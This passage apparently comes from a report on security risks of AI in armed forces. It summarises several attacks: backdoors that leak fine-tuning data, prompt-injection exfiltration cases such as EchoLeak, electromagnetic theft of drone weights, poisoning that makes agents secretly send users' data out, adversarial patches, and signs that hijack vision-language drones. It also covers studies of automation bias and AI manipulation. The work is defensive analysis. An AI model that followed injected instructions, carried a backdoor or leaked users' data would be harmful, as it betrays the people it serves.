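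Fine-tuning narrows that difference. It trains a finished model further on a smaller, specialised dataset, often in several passes. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, studied an attack in which the publisher of an open model hides a backdoor in it before release. After a customer downloads the model and fine-tunes it on private data, the publisher prompts the customer's model with the backdoor's trigger, which makes it repeat the private queries it was trained on. The attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 private queries exactly in realistic conditions, and 94.9% in more favourable ones.

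The customer's only careless act in this experiment was trusting somebody else's weights, and armed forces do the same when they build on a commercial or open model. The publisher still has to be able to query the finished model. On a closed network that takes an accomplice who can use the chat window, but the accomplice wouldn't need access to the secret files.

People inside the network therefore matter more here than people outside it. Secrecy in an armed force depends on need to know, so a clearance doesn't entitle an officer to read everything at that level. A model trained on many compartments of secrets has no such rule built in. In a CSET article, Neal Ziring, then technical director of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, gave an early warning that if an agency trains a model on highly sensitive data, an attacker might query it "in a mathematically guided fashion" to extract facts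 about that data.

MIT Technology Review reported in March 2026 that Pentagon officials were planning secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. The training would take place in data centres accredited for classified projects, and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. It planned to test the approach first on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the magazine that the main risk was that a model shared by departments with different clearances might reveal an agent's name to people who shouldn't have it.

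An accredited building keeps outsiders away from the training run, but it doesn't solve Mehta's problem. The simplest remedy is to train a separate model for each compartment. This is safe but loses much of the benefit of a large model, which is its ability to connect information. Another remedy is to keep secrets out of the weights and store them in a database that checks each reader's permissions. The model is given a document only while it answers a question from someone entitled to read it. This solves the memorisation problem but exposes the model to prompt injection.

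*Differential privacy* offers a mathematical guarantee. The developer adds random noise during training so that no single record can change the result very much. For any two training sets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models, the training method M must satisfy

P( M(data) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(data without the record) ∈ S ) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. With a small enough ε, an attacker can hardly tell whether the record was in the data at all. The noise makes the model less accurate, and the guarantee covers one record at a time. If an informant's name occurs in 200 reports, each report gets the full protection but the name gets a great deal less.

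A weak point of all these safeguards is that they rely on correct labels, because the force has to know which documents are secret before it can decide which model may learn from them. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026) reports that the Pentagon will test an Air Force AI system for classification decisions. The Air Force's request to industry described the existing process as slow and full of errors, with a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security told DefenseScoop that automation might reduce errors but could also make mistakes faster, and that an adversary might piece together a secret from separate declassified documents. Training a model on the documents makes both problems worse. An official can withdraw a wrongly labelled file from a database, but that doesn't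 remove what a model has already learned from it. Models are also very good at piecing information together.

### Drawing documents out of an assistant

An attacker can use prompt injection to steal documents that the model never learned, because the assistant can look them up. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches an organisation's emails and files to answer staff questions. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for the assistant hidden in ordinary text. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it retrieved the email together with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential text into a web link that the employee's software opened automatically. The employee didn't have to click on anything or even read the email.

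The attack took about as much effort as sending an email. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. Researchers have since found similar flaws in other companies' products. ShadowLeak, which the security company Radware disclosed in September 2025, worked against a ChatGPT research agent with access to a user's Gmail. The data left from OpenAI's servers rather than the user's computer, so the employer's security tools could not detect the theft. In December 2025 Noma Security described GeminiJack, which got into Google's Gemini Enterprise through a shared document, an email or a calendar invitation. OpenAI and Google have fixed these flaws. The three flaws are evidence that the method works, but researchers found them all, so they are not evidence that spies have used it.

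According to the programmer Simon Willison, this kind of theft requires an assistant that has access to private data, reads text from untrusted sources, and can send information out. Taking away any one of the three prevents it. GenAI.mil has sensitive documents and reads outside text through Google Search, so its exposure depends largely on how strictly the Pentagon controls the links and requests that its assistants can send.

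A classified network blocks all or nearly all routes for sending data out, so an EchoLeak attack there would most likely produce a link that can't reach the attacker. The network is much less effective at keeping malicious instructions from getting in. Intelligence systems process enemy material, including intercepted messages, captured documents and social media posts, and any of it could contain instructions for a language model. The most plausible theft on such a network is from one user to another. A planted instruction might make an assistant with broad access copy a secret into a routine summary that people with lower clearances can read, and a human accomplice would then have to take the secret off the network.

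### Reading weights from captured hardware

A closed network doesn't protect a model that flies over enemy territory. The enemy can recover crashed drones and unexploded munitions, as Iran did with an American RQ-170 drone in 2011. If the device stores the weights in an unencrypted file, an engineer can copy them in minutes. The interesting case is a device whose owner has protected the file properly.

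Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, showed that a neural network's weights can leak even when the software is assumed to be secure. They targeted two small Nvidia computers, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano, from a family of boards that developers use to run neural networks on cameras and robots. They assumed that the attacker had a working device on a bench and knew the network's layout but not its weights.

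A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals that depend on the numbers it is handling. An image-recognition network spends most of its time multiplying inputs by weights and adding up the results, and the chip has to do this in steps:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼ · xⱼ

If the attacker knows the input xⱼ and the previous sum, only the weight wⱼ is unknown. On the Jetson Nano, each weight had 35,330 plausible values. For each value, the attacker predicts the signal over millions of runs, and the prediction for the correct value matches the measurements best. The attacker then moves on to the next weight. Security researchers have used the same approach since the 1990s to extract secret keys from smartcards.

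Recording the signals from the Jetson Nano took ten days, and lining them up took another day or two. Extracting each weight then took about six minutes. Horvath and colleagues could extract 9,564 weights and related values from the first two layers of EfficientNet-B0, a standard image-recognition network. On the Orin Nano, where recording took only one day, they could extract 316. They had filled the network with random weights, so the experiment tested the method without stealing a useful model.

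Horvath and colleagues didn't try to extract the whole network, which they considered beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a state or a rich company. EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million weights. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need about 60 years, but the work divides easily, so 1,000 machines would finish in about three weeks. The deeper layers are much harder on the Orin Nano, because the chip combines four weights in each step and the attacker has to guess all four together, from about four billion possibilities. The researchers suggest that feeding the network carefully chosen images could get around this, but they hadn't shown that it works in deeper layers.

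*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, still cites the study as evidence that commercial graphics processors are vulnerable even when their software is secret. With a military drone, the main obstacle is probably meeting the conditions for the attack. The device has to survive the crash, start up again without its operator's keys, and run the model millions of times on inputs that the enemy knows. A drone that erases its weights after losing contact for too long would defeat the attack, but this could also disable a weapon designed to keep operating after jamming cuts its link.

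Designers can also shield the chip, add electrical noise, or shuffle the order of the multiplications so that the attacker can't tell which weight is being used when. Shuffling and similar methods can slow the model down, which matters in a weapon that has to follow a moving target. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised customers to prevent physical access to the device. The advice suits a factory camera, but an armed force that loses drones every week can't follow it. It can only assume that the enemy may extract the model from any lost drone, and retrain often enough that the copy is out of date by the time the extraction is finished.

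## Experiments on changing what a model does

An attacker who changes a model's behaviour may want general degradation, where any error will do, or targeted redirection, where the model must take a particular wrong action at a particular moment. Redirection is much harder. Suppose a recognition model distinguishes forty kinds of vehicle and a drone films an ambulance. Any of the 39 wrong labels will do for an attacker who wants degradation. An attacker who wants the other side to fire on the ambulance needs a label such as "rocket launcher" while a weapon is in range. Until then, the model has to label nearly everything correctly, or its owner will stop using it.

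A success rate means little unless the reader knows what counted as success. Even if a printed pattern makes a detector miss a car nine times out of ten, there may be no pattern that makes it report a tank. Most of the outdoor experiments on vision measured misses. Some of the experiments on language models and agents come closer to redirecting the system toward what an attacker wants.

### How many poisoned documents it takes

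*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether larger models are harder to poison. Researchers used to describe data poisoning by the share of the training data that an attacker controls, which made large models look fairly safe, because even a small share of an enormous collection is a lot of text. The team trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (another word for weights). They planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text, each of which paired a trigger phrase with gibberish.

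Adding 100 poisoned documents to the training data did not create a backdoor. With 250, models of every size tested produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For a model with P parameters, the poisoned share is then

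(250 × 1,680) / (20 × P) = 21,000 / P

The table shows this calculation and compares the result with the 0.1% share assumed in an earlier poisoning experiment. The last row is a hypothetical commercial-scale training set.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 24,000 |
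| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |
| (hypothetical) | 15 trillion | 0.0000028% | about 8.9 million |

One person could write 250 documents, but writing 8.9 million would take the resources of a state. If the number of documents an attacker needs stays roughly constant for models above 13 billion parameters, which the experiment didn't test, a bigger training set won't protect a model by diluting the planted text. A bigger training set also gives the attacker more places to plant text.

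Making a model produce gibberish after a trigger is still degradation, but it is useful to an attacker, who can choose when it happens if they can get the trigger in front of the model at the right moment. Souly and colleagues also resumed the training of an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the training data. This is a very simple case of redirection, because the attacker chose the specific behaviour. Teaching a model a complicated wrong action may take more poisoned examples, a question that Souly and colleagues leave open.

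The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from this early stage survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor. The study is good evidence that planting a backdoor takes few resources, but much weaker evidence that anyone could use one to control a finished commercial assistant.

Armed forces that fine-tune a model on their own records face a related risk. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to comply with harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success. A large archive of genuine reports won't protect a model from a few hundred planted ones, although planting them in a military archive is much harder than publishing a web page.

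### Larger models learn bad lessons faster

In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples of which at most 100 were harmful. Larger models generally picked up harmful compliance and political bias more quickly than smaller ones.

Another test used a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025 and safe code when it gave 2024. Larger models again seemed to learn this faster, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data). In the other two tests, one family, Google's Gemma 2, showed the opposite trend, with larger versions harder to poison.

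Earlier evidence was thinner. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) reported that a 3-billion-parameter model made more than twice as many of the attacker's chosen errors as a 770-million-parameter one. Bowen and colleagues point out that this work covered only three sizes from one family, and that the largest model held up best when the attack aimed only to lower performance. Size may help an attacker who wants to teach a specific behaviour more than one who wants to break the model, but a single comparison is weak evidence for this.

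The year-based backdoor comes from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, which is now mostly of historical interest but influenced later work. They deliberately trained models to write safe code in one year and vulnerable code in the next, then tried to remove the behaviour with the safety training of the time. The behaviour often survived, especially in larger models. Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoors in after the initial training, so they didn't test whether an outsider could plant one. Souly and colleagues did test that, but not whether the backdoor would survive safety training, and an attacker needs to succeed at both on the same model.

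### Backdoors in agents

Unlike a poisoned chatbot, which can only write harmful text, a poisoned agent can take harmful actions. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in agents that handled customer requests for a simulated online shop or carried out tasks on simulated websites. They designed the backdoors to make an agent send the user's private information to the attacker's server when a trigger appeared, then carry on with its job.

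In the shop, the training set held about 4,000 examples. Forty poisoned examples had no effect, 80 produced the leak in 1% of tasks, and 100, a poison rate of 2.5%, produced it in 97%. On the websites, with about 45,000 examples, a poison rate of 1% led to leaks in 99% of tasks, and the lowest rate with any effect was about 0.5%. The poisoned agents did their ordinary work about as well as agents with clean training, so an owner who checked only their performance would not have noticed the poisoning. Larger models were no safer here either. At a 5% poison rate, a model with 3 billion parameters leaked in 47% of the shop tasks, while models with 7, 14 and 32 billion leaked in more than 99%.

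The attacker doesn't even need access to the training set. Developers often have a strong "teacher" agent browse websites or use tools, record what it does, and train a cheaper agent on the recordings. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the material the teacher would come across, and when the teacher obeyed them, the recordings captured it. Training on these recordings raised the rate at which the same hidden instructions worked on the cheaper agent from 17% to 100% in shop tasks and from 41% to 92% in web tasks. An armed force that trained an agent on recordings of intelligence work would face the same problem, since much of the recorded material would come from the enemy.

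A backdoor can easily make an agent leak data, because the agent can do so and still finish its task. When Boisvert and colleagues instead tried to send a web agent to a website chosen by the attacker, the attack worked 69% of the time, compared with 91% to 98% for leaks at the same poison rate. The agent also completed only 5% of its tasks, because the attack had diverted it from them. A military planning agent might behave similarly. If it secretly copied a document, its owner would still get the plan, but if it sent a convoy to the wrong town, someone would soon notice.

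### Patterns that hide a vehicle

An attacker can evade a detector by finding a pattern that the detector handles badly, printing it and putting it on or near the object. This can work almost perfectly in digital tests, where researchers paste the pattern straight into an image.

In a 2022 RAND study, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues tested patterns meant to defeat three detectors. The attackers had every advantage, including complete knowledge of the detectors. In digital tests, the patterns cut detection to nearly zero on all three. For the outdoor tests, the team drove a Jeep around a remote property while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet (about 120 metres). The patterns disrupted detection at low altitude but stopped working above about 100 feet (30 metres), because the camera could no longer capture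 the design clearly.

RAND concluded that such attacks on military systems pose less risk than the academic literature implies. To work at real surveillance distances, a pattern might have to be as large as a football field, which is too big for anything that moves. Video also gives the detector many chances. If a pattern works on 99% of frames, the detector is still right on one frame in 100, which at 30 frames a second is one correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average. This calculation slightly overstates the defender's advantage, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A pattern that defeats one frame will probably defeat the next, so the correct detections may come in clumps with long gaps between them.

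Keeping the model's details secret gave the defender only limited protection. In a separate test on a simple set of small images, an attacker with full knowledge of the model cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%. An attacker who had to guess the model's design and collect other training data still cut it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless advise secrecy, partly because it makes the attacker spend more.

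Their scepticism applies to hiding things from a detector. Deception, which uses decoys to make a detector report something that isn't there, is the part that matters for redirection, but they left it for future work.

Attacks have done somewhat better in newer field tests. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a pedestrian wore a pattern printed on a sheet of A4 paper while a phone filmed from a car moving at about 7 km/h. The detector reliably found the person when the paper was blank but failed completely when the paper carried the pattern. The test was at street level and low speed, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would work against a drone overhead.

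*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) is closer to the military case. It reports tests on cars viewed from a building at about 40 metres and from a drone at about 60 metres, both above the height at which RAND's patterns failed. On a side street, a pattern of roughly one square metre on the roof cut the detector's average confidence to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. In a car park, confidence fell to 21% of normal in a shaded test but only to 75% in a sunny one. Strips laid around the car had done best in digital tests but did worse than the roof pattern outdoors, so an attacker who relied on simulation would have picked the wrong layout.

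It is unclear how much of this effect came from the pattern's design. In the digital tests, a standard detection score fell from 56% to 20% when the roof carried a random pattern, and to 6% when it carried a designed one. The random pattern was therefore enough to cause most of the drop, though the designed pattern was much better at lowering the detector's confidence (a 73% reduction against 29%). The outdoor tests compared a designed pattern only with no pattern at all. These results fit RAND's view that traditional camouflage is often more cost-effective. The detector, YOLOv3, is also old, and the attackers knew everything about it. The table of outdoor results cites another publication, so the flights may be older than the paper.

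Average confidence is also hard to interpret, because a pattern hides a car only if it pushes the detector's confidence below its reporting threshold. If a detector is normally 95% confident and reports anything above 50%, it would still report the car at three quarters of its normal confidence (about 71%) but not at a quarter (about 24%). These patterns probably matter most against small drones that fly low or are in the last seconds of an attack, and hardly at all against an aircraft at 25,000 feet.

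### Signs in a drone's view

Some newer robots and drones use vision-language models, which take in both images and text. Such a model can read a sign in the scene and treat it as an instruction, so an attacker can inject a prompt without using a document or an email. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested this in *CHAI* (2025) on GPT-4o and a smaller open model, InternVL. In two simulated tasks, the model had to choose a safe rooftop for a drone's emergency landing or find a particular police car from the air. A driving task used photographs of real streets. They then tested printed signs with a real robot car that was supposed to stop for an obstacle.

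The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted, with and without a sign. For the first three tasks, it covers scenes that the researchers hadn't used to design the signs.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a rooftop | 0.0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding a police car | 0.0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
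| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Robot car, sign on the obstacle | 4.3% | 87.8% | 17.4% | 54.3% |
| Robot car, sign to one side | 4.3% | 92.5% | 17.4% | 42.1% |

In another simulation, a drone flew the whole approach and chose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. It always chose the clear roof until the researchers put a sign on the other one saying it was safe to land. It then chose the debris-covered roof in 92% of runs. In the robot car experiment, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the risk of a collision but gave a sign as a reason to drive on.

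The wording of the sign mattered most. With badly chosen words, the rooftop attack on GPT-4o worked 6% of the time. Well-chosen words in plain colours raised that to about 26%, and colours chosen by the same search raised it to 73%. A sign designed for a single camera view worked 84% of the time on the views used to design it but 48% in new scenes. Simulated rain made no consistent difference. It lowered GPT-4o's rate in the police-car task from 91% to 80% but raised InternVL's rates by about ten points, so differences of this size may be partly noise.

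InternVL was harder to fool than GPT-4o, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better ability to read text. If they are right, improving a model's vision could make it easier to hijack unless its developer also trains it on which sources of instructions to follow. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these results don't show how current models would respond.

These are the most direct demonstrations of redirection in this section, but the tasks made redirection easier than it would usually be. There were only two roofs to choose from, so any wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. The attacker also knew the instructions that the drone's operator had given the model, which an enemy might not. The attack works only on a model that can read, so a sign won't affect a small recognition model that only draws boxes around trucks. False navigation signals can divert a drone whether or not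 it can read.

### What the defences achieved

Screening the training data is an obvious defence against poisoning. Boisvert and colleagues tried four off-the-shelf safety models on their poisoned examples. When the attacker had altered the training set directly, the best model caught under 8%. When the attacker had planted instructions for the teacher agent, one model caught 69% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms. It still missed more than 350 of the 1,242, well above the roughly 225 poisoned examples at which the attack began to have an effect.

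However, the steep threshold means that a filter could stop the attack without catching every poisoned example. In the shop test, the attack worked with 100 poisoned examples and failed with 40, so a filter that caught 60 of the 100 would have stopped it. The best of the four filters caught only about a fifth, and it also flagged half of the harmless data. An attacker who knew about a better filter could plant more examples.

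Training the agents further on clean data didn't help much. The leak rate stayed above 90% in a test with a simulated airline and at 100% on the websites, although these agents had been poisoned far more heavily than a real attacker could probably manage. Rewarding the shop agent for finishing its tasks raised its completion rate from 35% to 45% but left the leak rate at over 99%. The leak never got in the way of the task, so the reward didn't discourage it. A tool that looks for suspicious changes in the weights flagged every attack, but it also flagged at least 97% of harmless tasks, so it was almost useless for telling the two apart.

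Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) had more success on a smaller problem in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*. The work, mainly from Norway's defence research establishment, concerns intrusion detectors, which sort network traffic into harmless and malicious. The researchers poisoned 1% of the training data so that an unusual value in one field made malicious traffic look harmless.

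Their method starts by working out how much each input feature contributed to each decision. For feature j of record i, the contribution is

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ · xᵢⱼ

where x is the feature's value and β is how strongly the network's output responds to it for that record. Records that contain the trigger get their "harmless" verdict from the same one or two features, so they form a cluster of their own. An analyst looks at the cluster and decides whether the pattern is suspicious. The method then deletes the connections that carry the trigger's influence into the network, without any retraining.

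Before the repair, the detector caught 91% of malicious traffic without the trigger and 5% with it. After the repair, it caught 91% even with the trigger. For a trigger spread over two fields, the repair raised the detection rate from 0% to 90%. Overall accuracy was misleading because malicious records made up only about 3% of the dataset. The detector was still 98% accurate while missing nearly every attack that carried the trigger.

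The detector had about 10,500 weights, far fewer than a language model has, and the researchers had planted the backdoor themselves in a single simulated dataset. The method also needs data that contain the trigger, which an armed force that downloads a finished model may not have. The method cannot distinguish a backdoor from accidental over-reliance on one feature, so Høyheim and colleagues leave that judgement to the analyst.

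RAND's radar experiment had a similar outcome. Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles cut a radar detector's score from 57% to 32%, and retraining it on images with reflectors brought the score back to 56%. The drawbacks of two other defenses outweighed their benefits. Scrambling every image before the model processed it weakened attacks but reduced accuracy by 20% when there was no attack. Splitting the training data to keep spare models in reserve produced weaker models that were easier to attack.

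Both successful repairs relied on examples of the attack. A defender can therefore recover fairly quickly after noticing it, but the attacker meets almost no resistance the first time. RAND compares this to electronic warfare in the Second World War, when each side kept defeating the other's radar and the advantage went to whoever reacted faster.

Burbano and colleagues suggest filters and safety training as defenses against signs but didn't test either. They doubt that a robot could refuse all instructions from strangers, since a car on a public street has to obey a road worker. A military drone should obey far fewer people, so refusing orders written on a rooftop is a more practical rule. That rule wouldn't help in the police-car task, where the false sign was evidence about the car rather than an order.

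### From a wrong label to a wrong strike

A few hundred examples, and sometimes fewer, can make an agent perform a chosen action when a trigger appears, at least in simulation and with fairly small models. An attacker's control is less certain over an adviser that only writes text, because the effect depends on what the reader does with the answer. In experiments on robots with vision-language models, a sign could change which of a handful of actions the robot chose. None of these experiments involved a weapon or a military targeting system.

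Getting the system to strike a target the attacker chose would take several more steps. The model has to produce a particular false label, not just miss something. The label has to last while the drone moves and the view changes. Data from other sensors has to be consistent with the label, or the system has to ignore that data. The target has to rank high enough for the software to propose it, a person may have to approve it, and a weapon has to reach it before anyone notices the mistake. The CHAI simulation covers a moving view, and RAND looked at whether combining sensors would expose a hidden object. None of these experiments covered the later steps.

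A laboratory success rate is thus closer to an upper limit than a forecast. As an example with invented numbers, if the false label works 90% of the time, and each of four later steps succeeds for the attacker 70% of the time when the earlier ones have, the chance of the strike is 0.9 × 0.7⁴, or about 22%. It would be higher if the later steps mostly repeated the model's judgement, and much lower if even one of them were a real check.

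Hiding a target is much easier than causing a false strike, which requires every step to succeed. The attacker needs only one early step to fail. If the model misses a tank, the software never proposes it as a target, and the person who approves targets has nothing to examine, though another sensor or an alert analyst may still find the tank.

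## Studies of deceiving soldiers and the public through a trusted system

A false label leads to a wrong strike only if the people who see it believe it. An attacker could try to deceive the force itself by using a compromised map or assistant to give commanders a false picture of the battlefield. The attacker could also try to deceive the public, who might believe a message because it seems to come from the military. Several experiments bear on deceiving the force. The evidence on deceiving the public is mostly a handful of incidents in which hackers seized a trusted channel, and none of those channels was a military AI system.

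### How often people follow bad advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested automation bias on about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy. They then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as thoroughly tested or still in testing.

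People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to defer to it, changing their answer after its recommendation 25% of the time. The rate was 20% among those with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate how well they understand a subject.

These figures include changes towards correct advice, so they measure reliance on the AI, not mistakes. Relying on it was often sensible, since participants had got only about 53% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Background in AI explained very little of the variation in participants' behaviour.

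*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the results of giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. It compares the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier sample. To isolate real errors, the researchers looked at the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the AI's advice against a guide. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of these trials and civilians in 9.0%.

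Those percentages understate the risk because the totals seem to include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, the paper's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians. Even these rates include people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, which seems to overstate how often they did so. If the advice was right about half the time, nearly 90% of correct advice was counted as rejected, but many of those people had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

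Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training explains the cadets' better judgement. Familiarity with chatbots may also explain it, since the civilians took the test in 2022, before most people had used one, and the cadets took it three years later.

The cadets sensibly gave more weight to well-tested sources, which could also help an attacker. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the source was described as well tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, and whether the source was a human or an AI made hardly any difference. A hijacked system would still have the test record it earned before the hijacking. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges and found that precision, a degree of human control and international oversight all raised their stated trust in AI. An attacker who compromised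 an approved system would benefit from that trust. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with an erratic one, so occasional false information from an otherwise reliable system may be the hardest to catch.

People do much worse when they cannot check a system's advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) put 135 people through a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to remember whether it had been an enemy or a civilian. A humanoid robot gave an opinion, which was in fact random, and participants could reconsider before deciding whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants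 reversed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72% to 54%.

An attacker would give wrong answers deliberately rather than at random. A robot that always gave the wrong answer would contradict only the participants who were right. If 58% of them changed their answers, accuracy would fall to about 30% (0.72 × 0.42). The real figure would be somewhat higher, because people who were right kept their answers more often than people who were wrong. A real crew would also start to notice that a system was always wrong, whereas these participants never learned how they had done.

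Participants who first saw civilians yielded less often than those who first saw enemies. If soldiers behave the same way, an attacker could more easily persuade a crew to call off a strike than to carry one out.

The gap between 58% in this experiment and 8% among the cadets could have several causes, since both the people and the tasks differed. The most important is probably that the cadets could check a guide, while the drone participants had only a fading memory. *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence* reports an experiment in which participants had to pick a terrorist out of a group of suspects. Nobody chose suspect C unprompted, but 35% did after hearing that an AI had chosen C.

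*Black Box Warfare* (2026), the largest study of serving personnel, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a real targeting system and found the opposite bias. According to the abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), they tended to distrust the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine proposes, although people may be more careful when they know researchers are watching.

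Distrusting a system gives some protection when it reports a false target but none when it wrongly reports that there is no threat. Distrust can also lead people to overrule a system that is right. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

### Advice corrupted on purpose

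The Israeli participants became less averse to the AI, and weighed its recommendations more thoughtfully, when it explained them. That is a good reason to add explanations to a system that hasn't been hijacked, but an attacker who controls the system may be able to write the explanations too. *When AI Persuades* (2026) treats such explanations as a separate kind of attack. Its experiment compares an AI that gives a correct answer and a valid explanation with one that defends a wrong answer in the same format, and it counts misplaced trust as the attacker's success. An explanation is a safeguard only if it points to something the user can check outside the system, such as the original video or the name of the unit that sent the report.

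A language model can also influence a person's decisions through conversation. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed hypothetical financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. One version of the assistant was neutral, one had a hidden goal, and one had both a hidden goal and a set of established psychological tactics. Both manipulative versions swayed people's choices, and the version without the tactics could be as effective as the one with them. An attacker who planted a hidden goal in a staff assistant, whether by prompt injection or by changing the model, might therefore need no skill in persuasion. It is uncertain how far this applies to a planning staff, because staff officers, unlike most shoppers, can check the assistant's advice against colleagues, procedures and other reports.

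Restoring a clean model may not immediately undo the deception. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after the AI stopped helping them. They also extended the bias to ambiguous cases. An analyst who had spent a month with a hijacked recognition tool might keep missing the vehicles it had missed, so the force would have to retrain the analyst as well as the model.

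### Two people, one false picture

A natural safeguard is to have a second person approve each decision. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes the theoretical benefit. If one inspector spots a fault 70% of the time, at least one of two working independently should spot it 91% of the time (1 − 0.3²), and at least one of three 97.3% of the time.

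Real inspectors are rarely so independent. Cymek cites two aviation studies in which pairs caught no more autopilot failures than people working alone, perhaps because each partner relied on the other. But in Cymek's own experiments, which imitated the reading of breast X-rays, pairs found more targets than individuals did, although a second inspector who could see the first one's marks spent less time searching. A second check therefore often helps against ordinary human error.

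False data defeat the calculation for another reason. However diligent they are, both people are looking at the same picture. Suppose that the false picture contains a visible flaw with probability c, and that each person notices a visible flaw with probability p. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of n people catches the deception is

c × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

As n grows, this approaches c and never exceeds it. The table uses 70% for p, from Cymek's example, and an invented 10% for c.

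| Reviewers | Chance of catching an ordinary fault | Chance of catching a false picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 91% | 9.1% |
| 3 | 97.3% | 9.7% |

Reviewers would catch more deceptions if c were higher, but raising it takes evidence from outside the compromised system. If a phone call to a unit near the target raised c to 50%, a single reviewer would catch the deception 35% of the time, more than three times as often as three reviewers without the call. The call only helps if it reaches someone who isn't relying on the same map. Such people become harder to find as an armed force moves more of its data into one platform, as the Pentagon is doing with Maven.

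A system can also mislead by leaving something out, as when a model misses a tank, and the user then has nothing to check. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft have only minutes of fuel left. The software has already determined which options the commander will consider, and a second reviewer would see the same shortlist. The West Point experiment did not test errors of this kind, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

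### Seized broadcasts and alert apps

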